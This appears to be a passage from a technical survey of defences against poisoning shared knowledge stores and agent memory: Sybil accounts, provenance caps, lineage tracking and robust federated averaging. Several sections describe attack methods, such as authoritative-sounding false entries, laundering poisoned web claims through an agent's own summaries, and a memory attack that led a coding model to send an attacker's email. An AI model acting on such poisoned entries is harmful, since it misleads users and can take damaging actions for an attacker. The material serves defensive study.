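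A competing true claim made a large difference. When the store held one true claim and one false claim, the reader gave only the false answer in 15 percent of 160 cases and gave both answers in another 46. Including those 46, Qwen gave the false answer 60 percent of the time and Claude 16 percent. With three or more false claims against one true claim, the share of answers that were only false rose to 42 percent, though this figure is based on just 24 cases. All the cases with competing claims come from a single type of scenario, but they suggest that a store should keep a credible minority entry visible instead of deleting whichever side has fewer supporters.

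Li and colleagues also tested parts of two published systems. Mem0, a memory store for agents, merges duplicate entries. It absorbed 67 percent of the admitted claims with Gemma and 86 percent with Llama, but false adoption stayed between 0.32 and 0.51, about the same as with no filter. A-MemGuard checks whether a claim is consistent with its cited documents and similar stored beliefs. It rejected 18 percent of false claims with Llama and at most 1 percent with the other three models, because those claims came with supporting documents. With Claude, it held back about a third of the true claims and none of the false ones.

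To measure how much the agents' repetition contributed, Li and colleagues stopped them from reading the store but still let them write to it. Claude agents then proposed 2.2 claims per scenario instead of 8.3, so about three quarters of their output had depended on reading shared beliefs. The number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27, because the falsehoods came from the documents and the agents added agreement with them. The test used the policy that admits everything, so the effect of blocking reads under policies that count supporters is unknown.

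Asking agents to report their own copying is unlikely to be enough. Agents were instructed to name any shared belief a claim rested on, but in the basic scenarios, Qwen agents named none for any of their 78 claims. The software can instead log what each agent retrieved before it wrote an entry. The log shows what the agent could have copied, but not whether it did.

### Reviewing correlated entries or counting them once

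Qi and colleagues' system, GovMem, groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event, and treats each group as limited support for a claim. It then admits the claim, rejects it, or sends it to a person. Qi and colleagues tested it on 120 candidate memories from their own projects, which people had labeled as safe or unsafe to store. A simpler rule that checked sources and scope admitted 105, of which 37 percent were unsafe. GovMem admitted 31, of which one was unsafe, but it sent 69 percent of candidates to human review. The cruder rule that Li and colleagues borrowed, which sends everything correlated to review, was nearly as safe. It sent 49 percent of candidates to review and directly admitted 88 percent of the safe ones, compared with GovMem's 45 percent.

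The results were much worse on other people's data. Qi and colleagues selected 133 candidate memories from public records of coding agents, including 11 that had passed an automatic verification step. Human reviewers found none safe to store automatically. The supposed verification was often routine output from testing software, unrelated to the claim.

*Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, CAMA, that handles copies when a reader retrieves entries rather than when a contributor submits them, so the store does not have to reject anything. CAMA uses a trained model to group retrieved entries that rest on the same evidence, and extra copies do not give a group more weight. If nine of ten entries are copies of each other and the tenth is independent, CAMA ideally counts two pieces of evidence. When it finds too little independent evidence, it searches again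 with a different query or follows recorded links back to an entry's origin.

On one benchmark, Lin and colleagues added copies so that the entries supporting the correct answer were in the minority. CAMA recovered the correct answer in 71.2 percent of cases, compared with 33.5 percent for majority voting and 60.7 percent for the best competing method. Without the grouping step, it recovered 48.2 percent. The researchers made the copies themselves by paraphrasing and summarizing, and recorded where each came from. A poisoner would leave no such record, and without it CAMA's score fell to 63.4 percent.

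## Capping trust by where an entry came from

Scoring contributors and looking for copies both assume that a reader can tell contributors apart. Where accounts are free, one person can run hundreds that appear to be separate contributors, called Sybil identities. Each can have its own history and wording, so giving each account a low score does not limit their combined influence, and a test for copied text may miss them. A store can instead cap trust by channel, the route by which an entry arrives, such as a signed-in user, a database or a scraped web page. This helps because someone who can open a thousand accounts usually cannot write to a company's own database.

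### One person with many accounts

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. Two strangers online can prove they are different people only by doing something one person could not do alone, such as solving two hard computational puzzles at once. But a participant with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve 100 puzzles at once and obtain 100 identities. Unless everyone is tested at the same time, even a weak attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and obtain any number of identities.

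Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers does not help much. If a store admits anyone whom ten members vouch for, an attacker who obtains ten accounts can use them to admit as many more as they like. Douceur also showed that an attacker with the resources for only one account at a time can exploit members who test newcomers at different times. Among 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten, one group at a time, and end up with 100 identities that each have ten honest members vouching for them.

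The authority may be implicit. Some systems that Douceur discusses identified machines by network address, so they relied on the body that allocates addresses, and a change in that body's rules could break their security. A company knowledge base with staff logins similarly relies on the employer, who knows how many people work there. A public knowledge base seldom has a comparable authority.

Many communities make newcomers earn their standing. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. This deters people from abandoning a bad record and starting over. It does less against a patient attacker, because a script can put a hundred accounts through the same probation. An entry fee has a similar weakness, since a hundred accounts at a dollar each cost only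 $100.

### Reputation rules that resist fake accounts

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric rule for scoring accounts from their ratings of each other can resist Sybil identities. A symmetric rule bases scores only on the pattern of ratings, not on whose accounts they are. An attacker can therefore copy the whole network with fake accounts, including its most trusted member. The copy of that member has the same position in the pattern as the original, so it gets the same score. PageRank fails for this reason. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, adds that no symmetric rule is safe even against an attacker who creates just one extra account.

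A resistant rule must therefore give some accounts a special position, usually by measuring trust outward from the reader or from chosen members. EigenTrust does this with its pre-trusted peers, but that alone is not enough. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on personalised PageRank, a close relative of EigenTrust, in which an attacker and one fake account give each other very high ratings. In the EigenTrust formula with a = 0.1, these mutual ratings can multiply the attacker's score by up to 1 / (1 − 0.9²) = 5.3.

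Two other rules do better. The max-flow rule scores each account by how much trust can flow to it from the reader through trust links. No fake account can score higher than the attacker who created it, since all its trust must first reach the attacker. But the attacker can still overtake a rival whose trust flows through the attacker's account by cutting the link that carries it. Stannat and colleagues list max-flow as safe against overtaking, but Loiseau does not. PathRank, which ranks accounts by the shortest path from the reader, also prevents this kind of overtaking, because anyone whose shortest path runs through the attacker already ranks lower.

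These guarantees apply to each account separately, and Stannat and colleagues point out that many low-scoring accounts can still profit together. If the reader's only link to the attacker has a capacity of 10, each of 100 fake accounts behind it can score 10 under max-flow. A store that weighted votes by these scores would give the fake accounts a total weight of 1,000. To keep the total at 10, the store would have to make them share the link's capacity.

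Such rules also need a network of trust links that reaches most contributors. A reader who looks up a payments service in a public store probably has no link to the person who wrote the entry.

### Confident wording as a signal of reliability

If the store has no information about a contributor, an entry's wording may hint at its reliability, since people who are unsure tend to hedge. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tested how useful this clue is and how easily a poisoner can fake it. The experiments used Nous, a memory for AI agents that holds a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as which database a project uses. Each new entry changes the probabilities according to its reliability.

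At first the probabilities didn't help. On three conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long dialogues, Nous answered 69.6 percent of 385 questions correctly according to a language-model judge, while a version that simply kept the newest value scored 72.5 percent. Singh attributes this to the dialogues seldom containing contradictions and to the software giving every entry the same reliability. In a simulation with many contradictions, Nous scored 67 percent when all reliabilities were equal, compared with 74 percent for keeping the newest value. When Nous received the sources' true reliabilities, it scored 100 percent. Weighting entries by source therefore helps mainly where entries conflict and the reader has real information about which sources are more reliable.

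Singh then had a language model estimate reliability from wording, with words like "maybe" lowering the estimate and words like "confirmed" raising it. Confident statements received 0.95 on average and hedged ones 0.23. In 48 of 60 invented scenarios, confident speakers were usually right. Nous with these estimates found the current value in all 48, compared with 90 percent for a language model that read all the statements and 67 percent for keeping the newest value. In the other 12, the true statements were hedged and the false ones confident, and Nous was wrong every time.

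A poisoner can easily create the second situation. When Singh worded false entries authoritatively, as in "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", they received an average score of 0.96. Singh wrote both the false entries and the software that scored them, so the result shows that the method can fail, but not how often real attackers defeat the products that use it.

### A ceiling set by the channel

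Singh's remedy is a provenance cap, an upper limit on trust that depends on the channel. The operator assigns each channel a tier between 0 and 1, and an entry's reliability is the lower of the tier and the score for its wording:

reliability = min(channel tier, wording score).

If scraped web pages have a tier of 0.2, the confident MongoDB claim gets 0.2 instead of 0.96. A hedged remark from a signed-in colleague with a tier of 0.9 might get 0.25. Wording can lower an entry's reliability but can't raise it above the channel's cap. OpenCTI, a platform for sharing information about cyberattacks, sets similar caps for its users.

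To test the cap, Singh simulated a belief supported by four trusted entries, then added as many as 50 false ones through a channel with a tier of 0.2. The table shows the percentage of 400 trials in which the false value won.

| Strategy | 1 false entry | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Majority of entries | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reliability from wording alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
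| Provenance cap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The protection came entirely from the tiers. When Singh gave the false entries the same trust as the true ones, the attack succeeded every time. The simulation also used an oracle that assigned every entry the correct tier. A working system would have to identify the channel itself, and an attacker would try to make it misidentify the channel.

### Where the guarantee ends

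Singh reports that the cap withstands any number of false entries if the channel's tier is at most 0.5, and fails above about 0.55. The log-odds formula explains both figures for a question with two possible answers. If the four trusted entries each have a reliability of 0.9 (an assumed value), they contribute 4 × 2.20 = 8.8. At a tier of 0.55, each false entry contributes 0.20, so 50 of them contribute 10.0 and outweigh the trusted entries. At 0.54, each contributes 0.16, and the total of 8.0 is too low to displace the true value. At 0.5, each contributes nothing, so their number makes no difference.

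The upper figure thus depends on the size of the flood. At a tier of 0.54, 55 false entries would be enough, and at 0.51 it would take 220. Only a tier of 0.5 or lower protects against an attacker with unlimited accounts. (The same arithmetic makes one row of the table puzzling. A single false entry at 0.96 contributes 3.2, which should not outweigh 8.8, so the simulation probably gave the trusted entries much lower scores when it judged them by wording alone.)

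Tiers below 0.5 produce negative weights, which create a danger that Singh's floods of false entries could not reveal. At a tier of 0.2, each entry adds −1.39 to the claim it makes, so an attacker could flood the web channel with the *true* claim, and seven such entries would overturn the four trusted ones. Setting negative weights to zero prevents this, but a channel with a tier of 0.5 or lower then has no influence on a yes-or-no question.

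The safe tier also falls when a question has more than two possible answers. Singh's formula gives the observed answer a likelihood equal to the reliability r and divides the remaining 1 − r equally among the other answers. With n possible answers, an entry is neutral at r = 1/n and supports its answer at any higher r. The table applies this formula to 50 false entries against four trusted ones with a reliability of 0.9.

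| Possible answers | Neutral tier | 50 false entries win above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.544 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.387 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.136 |

With ten possible answers, 22 false entries would be enough to defeat even the 0.2 tier from Singh's test. Nous adds each new value it observes to its list of possible answers, so an attacker could probably lengthen the list to ten by submitting junk answers first. A fixed tier is therefore not safe for every question, and a firm guarantee also needs a limit on the total log-odds from each channel.

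### Laundering through a trusted tool

A poisoner who cannot use a trusted channel directly may launder a claim, which means passing it through a trusted intermediary so that it no longer shows its untrusted origin. For example, an agent might read a poisoned web page, summarize it, and save the summary under its own name. If the store gives the summary the agent's tier of 0.9 instead of the web page's 0.2, five such summaries outweigh four trusted entries.

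In Singh's simulation, laundering restored the attack's success rate to 100 percent. Giving the laundered entries the tier of their original source returned the rate to 0, but Singh did not build software to find that source. In a small demonstration with coding assistants, a false claim from the web that the project had "migrated to MongoDB" misled an assistant that kept all entries, but not one that used the cap. When the claim came through a trusted tool, it also misled the assistant with the cap, unless that assistant knew where the tool had got it.

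Laundering is harder to detect than the false labels that defeated the source-type gate in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark. With laundering, every label is accurate because the trusted agent did write the summary, but the label records only that last step.

### Following an entry back to its origin

In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) built a memory system that records which stored entries an agent had in its context when it wrote a new one. These become the new entry's parents. Each parent has a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the new text, and the new entry inherits the least trusted label among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold. If a summary is based on an untrusted web page, and a recommendation on that summary, the recommendation is also untrusted as long as the page's weight in the summary and the summary's weight in the recommendation both exceed the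 threshold.

The record must also be hard to forge. The writer uses a cryptographic key to sign each entry's text, its parents and their weights. An append-only log stores a fingerprint of every entry, so nobody can secretly delete one. Ouyang and Hou showed with three scripted attacks that signatures alone do not stop laundering.

| Did the attack succeed? | No defence | Signatures only | Signatures and lineage |
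|---|---|---|---|
| Entry from an unregistered writer | yes | no | no |
| Poisoned entry saved under the agent's own key | yes | yes | no |
| Poisoned source that the agent summarizes | yes | yes | no |

In a test with live models, an agent summarized an untrusted document from a supplier in one session and saw only the summary in the next. Without a defence, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email the attacker wanted in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never sent the email, but with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as 16 percent.

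The weights are the weakest part of the design. The simplest method gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1, which accounts for everything the system retrieved but spreads distrust quickly. Suppose an agent retrieves five random entries each time it writes a new one, and 10 percent of the store is untrusted. Then 41 percent of new entries become untrusted (1 − 0.9⁵). Once 41 percent of the store is untrusted, 93 percent of new entries do.

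A language model can instead estimate how much each parent mattered, but a long chain of entries may then escape the cap. Ouyang and Hou simulated a chain in which the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 30 percent weaker. The fifth link has a weight of 0.22, so the origin is lost there with a threshold of 0.3 but not with a threshold of 0.1. When no parent passes the threshold, MemLineage by default labels the new entry as trusted. An attacker who tricks the model into giving every parent a low weight can therefore get a poisoned entry labeled as trusted. Operators can change the default to untrusted, but this causes more false alarms.

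MemLineage limits the harm from excessive distrust by leaving untrusted entries readable. It checks labels only before sensitive actions, such as sending money or running code, and can look for a trusted substitute. If an untrusted note names one payment recipient and a trusted bill names another, the system uses the bill. On six banking tasks that each contained an attack, this version blocked all six attacks and completed five of the users' tasks. Without lineage, one attack succeeded and the agent completed only two tasks. But the benchmark's answer key supplied the trusted bills, so this experiment also assumed that someone had already labeled the sources correctly.

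Tracking works only where one operator controls the software that records the parents. Ouyang and Hou assume that the attacker cannot tamper with it, and they treat messages from agents on other people's computers as external. In a public knowledge base, a stranger's agent could read a poisoned page, write an entry, and leave the page out of the record. A valid signature would prove who submitted the entry, but not that its list of parents was complete. A store should therefore cap a stranger's entry at the stranger's tier. Declared parents should be able to lower the entry's tier but not raise it, as with wording in Singh's rule.

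### True corrections from a low tier

The cap treats a true correction from an untrusted channel the same as a false one. Singh measured the effect by sending correct updates from a reliable source through a channel with a tier of 0.3. Accuracy on the contradictory scenarios fell from 100 percent without the cap to an average of 54 percent with it. It was 88 percent where conflicts were rare and 21 percent in the scenarios with the most false reports. Singh describes the corrections as underweighted, but with two possible answers, a correction at 0.3 contributes −0.85 and so makes the outdated value look more likely. Setting negative weights to zero would probably recover some of the lost accuracy, but a correction with zero weight still cannot replace an outdated belief.

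A well-calibrated tier would not solve this problem. Perhaps 80 percent of the technical claims on scraped web pages are true, which would justify a tier of 0.8 if errors were random. But at 0.8, seven false pages outweigh four trusted entries with a reliability of 0.9. To stop a flood, the operator has to set the tier according to what an attacker could place on the channel, so the honest pages, which are the majority, get much less weight than their accuracy justifies.

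Dividing channels more finely reduces this drawback. "The web" is a poor channel because it combines Stripe's own documentation with pages that anyone can publish. An operator could give the documentation site a high tier. This relies on the domain registry, an implicit authority of the kind Douceur described, to ensure that only Stripe controls its domain name. New domains are cheap, so unknown sites should start in the bottom tier and move up only after someone has checked them. Sites that the public can edit, such as a forum on a company's domain, need a separate, lower tier.

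## How far to rely on peers, and what resistance to poisoning costs in learning

A provenance cap protects readers partly by ignoring true corrections. Other defences have a similar drawback, because a rule that limits how far strangers can mislead a reader also limits how much the reader can learn from honest ones. A small model shows what the best compromise depends on.

### The best weight in a simple model

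A reader wants to know how many seconds a service takes to respond. Their own measurements give an estimate with variance (average squared error) v1, and their peers' pooled estimate has variance v2. With probability q, an attacker has shifted the peers' estimate by B seconds, equally often up or down and independently of the reader's own error. The reader weights the peers' estimate by w and their own by 1 − w.

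All the errors average zero and are independent, so their squares add up. The expected squared error of the combined estimate is

(1 − w)² × v1 + w² × (v2 + qB²).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w = v1 / (v1 + v2 + qB²).

The table uses v1 = 0.25 and v2 = 0.01, except where it states otherwise. In the rows with attacks, q = 0.05.

| Situation | Best weight on peers | Expected squared error |
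|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.96 | 0.010 |
| Attacks with B = 1 | 0.81 | 0.048 |
| Attacks with B = 5 | 0.17 | 0.209 |
| B = 1, reader has ten times the data (v1 = 0.025) | 0.29 | 0.018 |
| No attacks, peers' service is 0.5 seconds slower | 0.49 | 0.127 |

Readers with more data of their own should discount their peers more. The correct weight for the same peers is 0.81 for one reader and 0.29 for another, so no single published weight would be right for everybody. A store can instead publish how accurate the peers are and let readers work out their own weights.

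Limiting the possible damage, B, lets a store trust its peers more. Because B is squared, reducing it helps more than reducing the attack rate by the same factor. Cutting B from 5 to 1 raises the weight as much as cutting the attack rate from 5 percent to 0.2 percent. A store could limit B by rejecting values outside a plausible range.

An honest peer's entries also need a discount if the peer's setting differs from the reader's. A constant difference of d seconds adds d² to the denominator. In the last row this adds 0.25, five times as much as the attacks with B = 1.

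In this model, some reliance on peers always helps, because any weight below twice the best one beats working alone. At B = 5, that upper limit is 0.33. A reader who kept the no-attack weight of 0.96 would have an expected squared error of 1.17, nearly five times the 0.25 they would get working alone.

### When the attacker responds to the weight

This illustrative model treats q and B as fixed, but a real attacker can wait until readers trust the store before attacking. If a reader has seen no attacks for a year and set the weight at 0.96, a shift of 5 seconds will move their answer by 4.8 seconds. No fixed positive weight is safe if the attacker can choose any B. The reader should therefore set B to the largest shift that could get past the store's checks, which may be much larger than any past attack.

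Attackers may also target trusting readers more often. If B = 5 and q is a tenth of the weight, a reader who repeatedly measures the attack rate and adjusts to it ends up at a weight of 0.27. A reader who anticipates that more trust will draw more attacks would choose 0.23.

A reader can limit B by comparing the two estimates. Without an attack, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √0.26 = 0.51 seconds. If the reader ignores the peers whenever the gap exceeds three standard deviations, they discard an honest estimate about once in 370 times and block almost every shift of 5 seconds. A shift of 1 second still gets through 85 percent of the time, so a sensible attacker would choose a shift near that size. The rule also rejects honest peers nearly half the time if their service is 1.5 seconds slower, because the reader can't tell from the estimate alone why it differs.

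### The Influence Limiter

In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), Resnick and Sami summarize the Influence Limiter, a defence that works without an estimate of the attack rate. They designed it in 2007 for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a target user will like. In a knowledge base, the target would be the reader and the prediction would be the store's confidence in an entry.

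Ratings arrive one after another, and each can change the prediction. When the target later rates the item, the system raises each rater's balance by the amount their change reduced the error, or lowers it by the amount their change increased the error. On the next item, it limits each rater's influence so that the worst possible harm is no larger than their balance. Everyone starts with a balance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage the operator will tolerate. No account can do more than c/n of net harm, so n accounts together can do at most c, whatever share of the raters is honest.

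The system might use the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. To limit the total damage from 100 accounts to 1, the operator gives each newcomer a balance of 0.01. A newcomer reports a true entry and tries to raise confidence in it from 0.5 to 0.9. If the entry were false, that change would increase the squared error by 0.56, which exceeds the newcomer's balance, so the system lets the confidence rise only to 0.51. Once the reader confirms the entry, the newcomer's balance roughly doubles. After seven such entries it exceeds 0.56, and the eighth entry has its full effect. With protection against 10,000 accounts, the newcomer starts at 0.0001, and the fifteenth entry is the first to have its full effect.

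The system therefore discards most of the value of an honest contributor's first entries. Resnick and Sami proved that the total loss per contributor grows at most in proportion to log(n/c), so protecting against a hundred times as many accounts adds only a fixed amount to it.

In 2008 they proved that no other design can do fundamentally better, because any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each genuine rater that also grows with log(n/c). The proof uses attackers who rate at random. If 100 accounts answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there is a good chance that one of them gets the first six or seven right. With 10,000 accounts, one may well get the first thirteen right. That account's record looks the same as an informed contributor's, so the system has to limit both until the record is longer than luck would explain.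 If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, no record is long enough, and a robust system must discard everything genuine raters contribute.

The Influence Limiter also gives no credit to accounts that simply copy what the store already holds, because credit comes only from improving the prediction. A poisoner could still build up credit by being the first to submit obvious facts.

The guarantee has two larger gaps. It counts only the immediate change in the prediction, so it misses entries that do harm by misleading later contributors or the software that combines their ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a serious threat where the attacker can anticipate how the software will react. The guarantee also covers only net damage over all items, so a contributor may do as much harm with one entry as they did good with all their earlier ones. This would be tolerable if all errors were equally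 harmful, but Jia Tan's sound changes to XZ Utils did not make up for a backdoor. An operator would therefore have to measure harm by its consequences rather than by prediction error.

### Learning a rule when some users lie

Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, calculated how much more data a group needs when some of its members lie. Each of n users has different examples, such as recordings of speakers with different accents, but the same rule gives the correct labels for all of them. At most a fraction η of the users are adversarial and may supply any labels. The goal is to give every truthful user an accurate classifier, a rule that sorts examples into two classes.

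Qiao measures overhead, the number of samples the whole group needs divided by the number one user would need. If all n users learn alone, the overhead is n. If everyone is truthful and shares, it is roughly ln n. If a fraction η of users may be liars, Qiao's algorithm achieves about ηn + ln n, up to a constant factor, as long as the number of users is not large compared with the complexity of the rule being learned. For 1,000 users, ignoring the constants, the overhead is about 7 with no liars, 17 if there may be 10 and 57 if there may be 50. In the last two cases, most of the overhead comes from the possible liars, but sharing still takes far fewer samples than learning alone.

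The algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it collects examples from the users who still lack a classifier and looks for one classifier that fits all the examples from at least 90 percent of them. This classifier will very probably be accurate for at least half of the users in the round. The algorithm tests it on fresh examples from each user, and those for whom it works keep it and leave. The liars may stay, so their possible share of the remaining group rises. When that share passes 10 percent, the algorithm stops pooling data and each remaining user learns alone.

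Truthful users with unusual data are likely to be among those left. The algorithm cannot tell them from the liars, so it discards what they could have learned from one another. Qiao proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In the worst case, one truthful user has all the informative examples, and ηn liars present similar examples with labels they chose themselves. Any algorithm must then collect a full set of samples from each of these users to be sure of serving the truthful one.

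Learning a single classifier that works for everybody is impossible if even one user lies. Suppose only two users have examples of a certain kind, and one labels them "yes" and the other "no". No amount of data can reveal which one is lying. Giving each user a separate classifier avoids the problem because the truthful user can rely on their own labels. A knowledge base that has to give every reader the same answer has the same problem as the single classifier whenever two contributors disagree about something nobody else has seen.

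A shared store also needs to record who supplied each entry. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) proves that learning can succeed when fewer than half of the sources are manipulated, but that merging all the data and then applying a robust training method cannot work in general. It also shows that adding sources does not necessarily help, and that approaching the best possible accuracy requires more samples from each source. This suggests that a store may gain more from a few dozen contributors with long records than from thousands who wrote one entry each.

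Qiao's algorithm saves data but can require an impractical amount of computation. It may have to try every group containing 90 percent of the users, and with 1,000 users there are more than 10¹³⁹ such groups. Qiao conjectured that any efficient algorithm would lose nearly all the benefit of sharing once the number of liars grows with the number of users.

### Tuning collaboration in federated learning

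In federated learning, machines called clients train a model together while each keeps its own data. Usually, each client sends proposed changes to the model, and a server averages them. A hostile client can send anything, so the server often uses a robust average, such as a trimmed mean, which removes the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest.

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, worked out how far each client should rely on the group. Their collaboration level λ is the weight on the group's robust average, with 1 − λ on the client's own data. In the simplest case, where each client estimates the mean of its own data and there are many clients, the best level is approximately

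λ = v / ((1 + κ) × v + d² + κΔ²).

Here v is the variance of the client's own estimate, d is its distance from the average honest client, and Δ² is the average of d² over all honest clients. The coefficient κ measures how far hostile clients can pull the robust average, and is about f / (n − 2f) when f of the n clients are hostile. With no hostile clients, κ is 0 and the formula becomes v / (v + d²), the same as in the simple model with many honest peers, though the setting is different. The term κΔ² appears because hostile clients can do more harm when honest clients differ widely.

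The table applies the formula to the default settings from Allouah and colleagues' simulations, then changes one setting at a time.

| Setting | Best collaboration level |
|---|---|
| Default: 100 of 600 clients hostile, 20 data points each | 0.59 |
| No hostile clients | 0.74 |
| 150 hostile clients | 0.49 |
| Honest clients all alike | 0.80 |
| Honest clients twice as far apart | 0.33 |
| 200 data points each | 0.18 |

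The number of hostile clients matters less here than how much data each client has. The formula minimizes an upper bound on the error, so it may not give the exact optimum, but the best levels in the simulations followed trends very similar to the formula's. With 150 hostile clients, the right level halved the error compared with working alone.

Allouah and colleagues derived a rougher formula, with a cut-off, for sorting examples into two classes. If the client's data differ from the group's by more than about √(P/m), where P is the complexity of the model and m is the number of local examples, the client should not collaborate at all, even if everyone is honest. In the simple model, a small weight always helped. The result differs here because the dissimilarity term in the classification bound is proportional to λ instead of λ². The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so the cut-off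 can guide a decision but should not be hard-coded in software.

They then trained models on handwritten digits and on phishing data with 20 clients, some of them attackers who sent the reverse of the correct changes. When nine of the 20 were hostile, full collaboration gave less than 50 percent accuracy on the clients' own test data. With three or six hostile clients and few local examples, an intermediate level of collaboration beat both full collaboration and learning alone.

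*Whom to Trust?* (2025) reports that most collaborative methods that give each client its own model fail to outperform learning alone. The paper's own method, FedMosaic, outperforms it by weighting peers according to their competence on each kind of example, which resembles scoring a contributor separately by subject.

### Guarding against attackers who are not there

The operator of a trimmed mean must choose how many hostile clients to allow for. For each number in the update, the method drops that many of the highest values and the same number of the lowest. With 16 clients and an allowance of seven, it keeps only two of the 16 values, even if every client is honest.

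Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, proved what a wrong allowance costs. ("Byzantine" is the technical term for clients that may send anything.) If the allowance a is smaller than the true number f of hostile clients, the error can grow without limit. If it is large enough, the lasting error in the worst case is proportional to

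a / (n − f − a) × G²,

where G² measures how much the honest clients differ. No method that tolerates a hostile clients can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For 16 honest clients, the fraction rises from 0.33 at an allowance of four to 0.78 at seven.

They also trained an image classifier with 16 clients. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in percent, when the clients had very different mixes of images and when they had similar ones.

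| Allowance | No attackers, different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With no attackers present, the largest allowance for attackers reduced performance by little more than 2 percentage points when the clients had similar data. The loss rose to 22 points when their data differed, because the trimmed values came from honest clients whose data contained information the others lacked. Allowing for one attacker too few was far worse in both cases. An operator who is unsure how many attackers to expect is therefore safer overestimating, especially if the contributors work in similar settings.

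With different data and an allowance of four, accuracy was higher with four attackers (54.6) than with none (48.5). The attackers sent random noise, which probably filled many of the extreme positions, so that trimming removed fewer honest values. Attackers who imitated honest clients would not have raised accuracy as much.

### Sharing only what is common

If differences between honest contributors make attacks more harmful, one solution is to pool only the knowledge that is the same for everyone. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) split each client's model into a shared part, which turns the raw input into useful features, and a personal part, which uses those features to make predictions for that client. In each round, every client fits the personal part to its own data and then proposes a change to the shared part. The server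 combines the proposals with a robust average.

Fitting the personal part first removes much of the disagreement among honest clients. Their proposals still differ because of noise and an imperfect shared part, but these differences shrink as training continues and clients gather more data. Toso and colleagues proved that the permanent error from differences between honest clients then disappears. The proof assumes that fewer than half of the clients are hostile, that one set of features suits all the honest ones, and that each client fits its personal part exactly. Attackers can still add an error that shrinks only as each client collects more of its own data, so a client with very few examples remains exposed.

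A knowledge base could apply the same idea by separating general claims from local values. For example, it might be worth sharing that an internal service's documentation understates its batch timeout, while the specific value of 15 seconds belongs in the company's own store. Contributors would then have fewer honest reasons to disagree about the shared entry, so a hostile version would be easier to spot.

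### The threshold for action

A discount determines how confident a reader should be in an entry, but the confidence needed to act on it depends on the possible gain and loss. If acting on a true entry gains G and acting on a false one loses L, acting is worthwhile on average when confidence exceeds L / (L + G). The Stripe reader's 0.9 is one case of this rule.

The threshold can also be very low. Suppose a stranger's entry warns that a program will delete its log files tonight unless someone changes a setting. Making the change takes 10 minutes, and losing the files would waste 600. Acting on a true warning saves 590 minutes, so the threshold is 10 / 600, or about 0.017. A reader who thinks the warning has only a 10 percent chance of being true should still make the change, because ignoring a true warning would waste far more time than acting on a false one. But the calculation must also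 include any harm a poisoner could do through the recommended action. The XZ backdoor, for example, reached its victims as an ordinary software update.

Building caution about the consequences of error into the discount distorts the result when readers combine entries, because the caution is counted once for every entry. Suppose an operator lowers every confidence of 0.8 to 0.7 to be safe. Three independent entries that agree should take a reader from even odds to a probability of 0.985, but the lowered figures give only 0.927, so a reader with a threshold of 0.95 would wrongly refuse to act. A threshold applies caution only once, after the reader has combined the evidence.

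The same separation works for quantities. If a timeout one second too short does nine times as much harm as one a second too long, the reader should choose the 90th percentile of the values they consider possible. In the simple model without attacks, with errors that follow a bell curve, this means adding 0.13 seconds to the combined estimate. A reader working alone would add 0.64 seconds. The unequal harm changes the margin but not the best weight on the peers, which remains 0.96.

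High stakes affect the discount in one way, by attracting attackers. Suppose honest contributors are right 95 percent of the time, and poisoners write one in 1,000 entries about date formats but one in ten entries about where to send a payment. A date-format entry is then true with a probability of about 0.95, and a payment entry with a probability of about 0.86. The payment entry needs a larger discount because it is more likely to be false, and a higher threshold because a mistake would cost more. If that threshold is 0.99, the reader needs confirmation from another source before paying.

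## Checking entries, and abstaining when sources conflict

A reader can sometimes test an entry directly instead of seeking confirmation from another source. If an easy test settles whether a claim is true, its author hardly matters.

Suppose acting on a true entry saves G minutes, acting on a false one wastes L minutes, and a conclusive test takes c minutes. If the reader's confidence that the entry is true is p, testing first beats acting at once when c is less than (1 − p) × L, and beats ignoring the entry when c is less than p × G. Testing is therefore the best choice when p is between c / G and 1 − c / L. The table applies this to the Stripe reader, who saves 4 minutes by acting on a true entry and wastes 36 by acting on a false one.

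| Time the test takes | Test if confidence is between |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0.03 and 0.997 |
| 1 minute | 0.25 and 0.97 |
| 3 minutes | 0.75 and 0.92 |
| More than 3.6 minutes | never |

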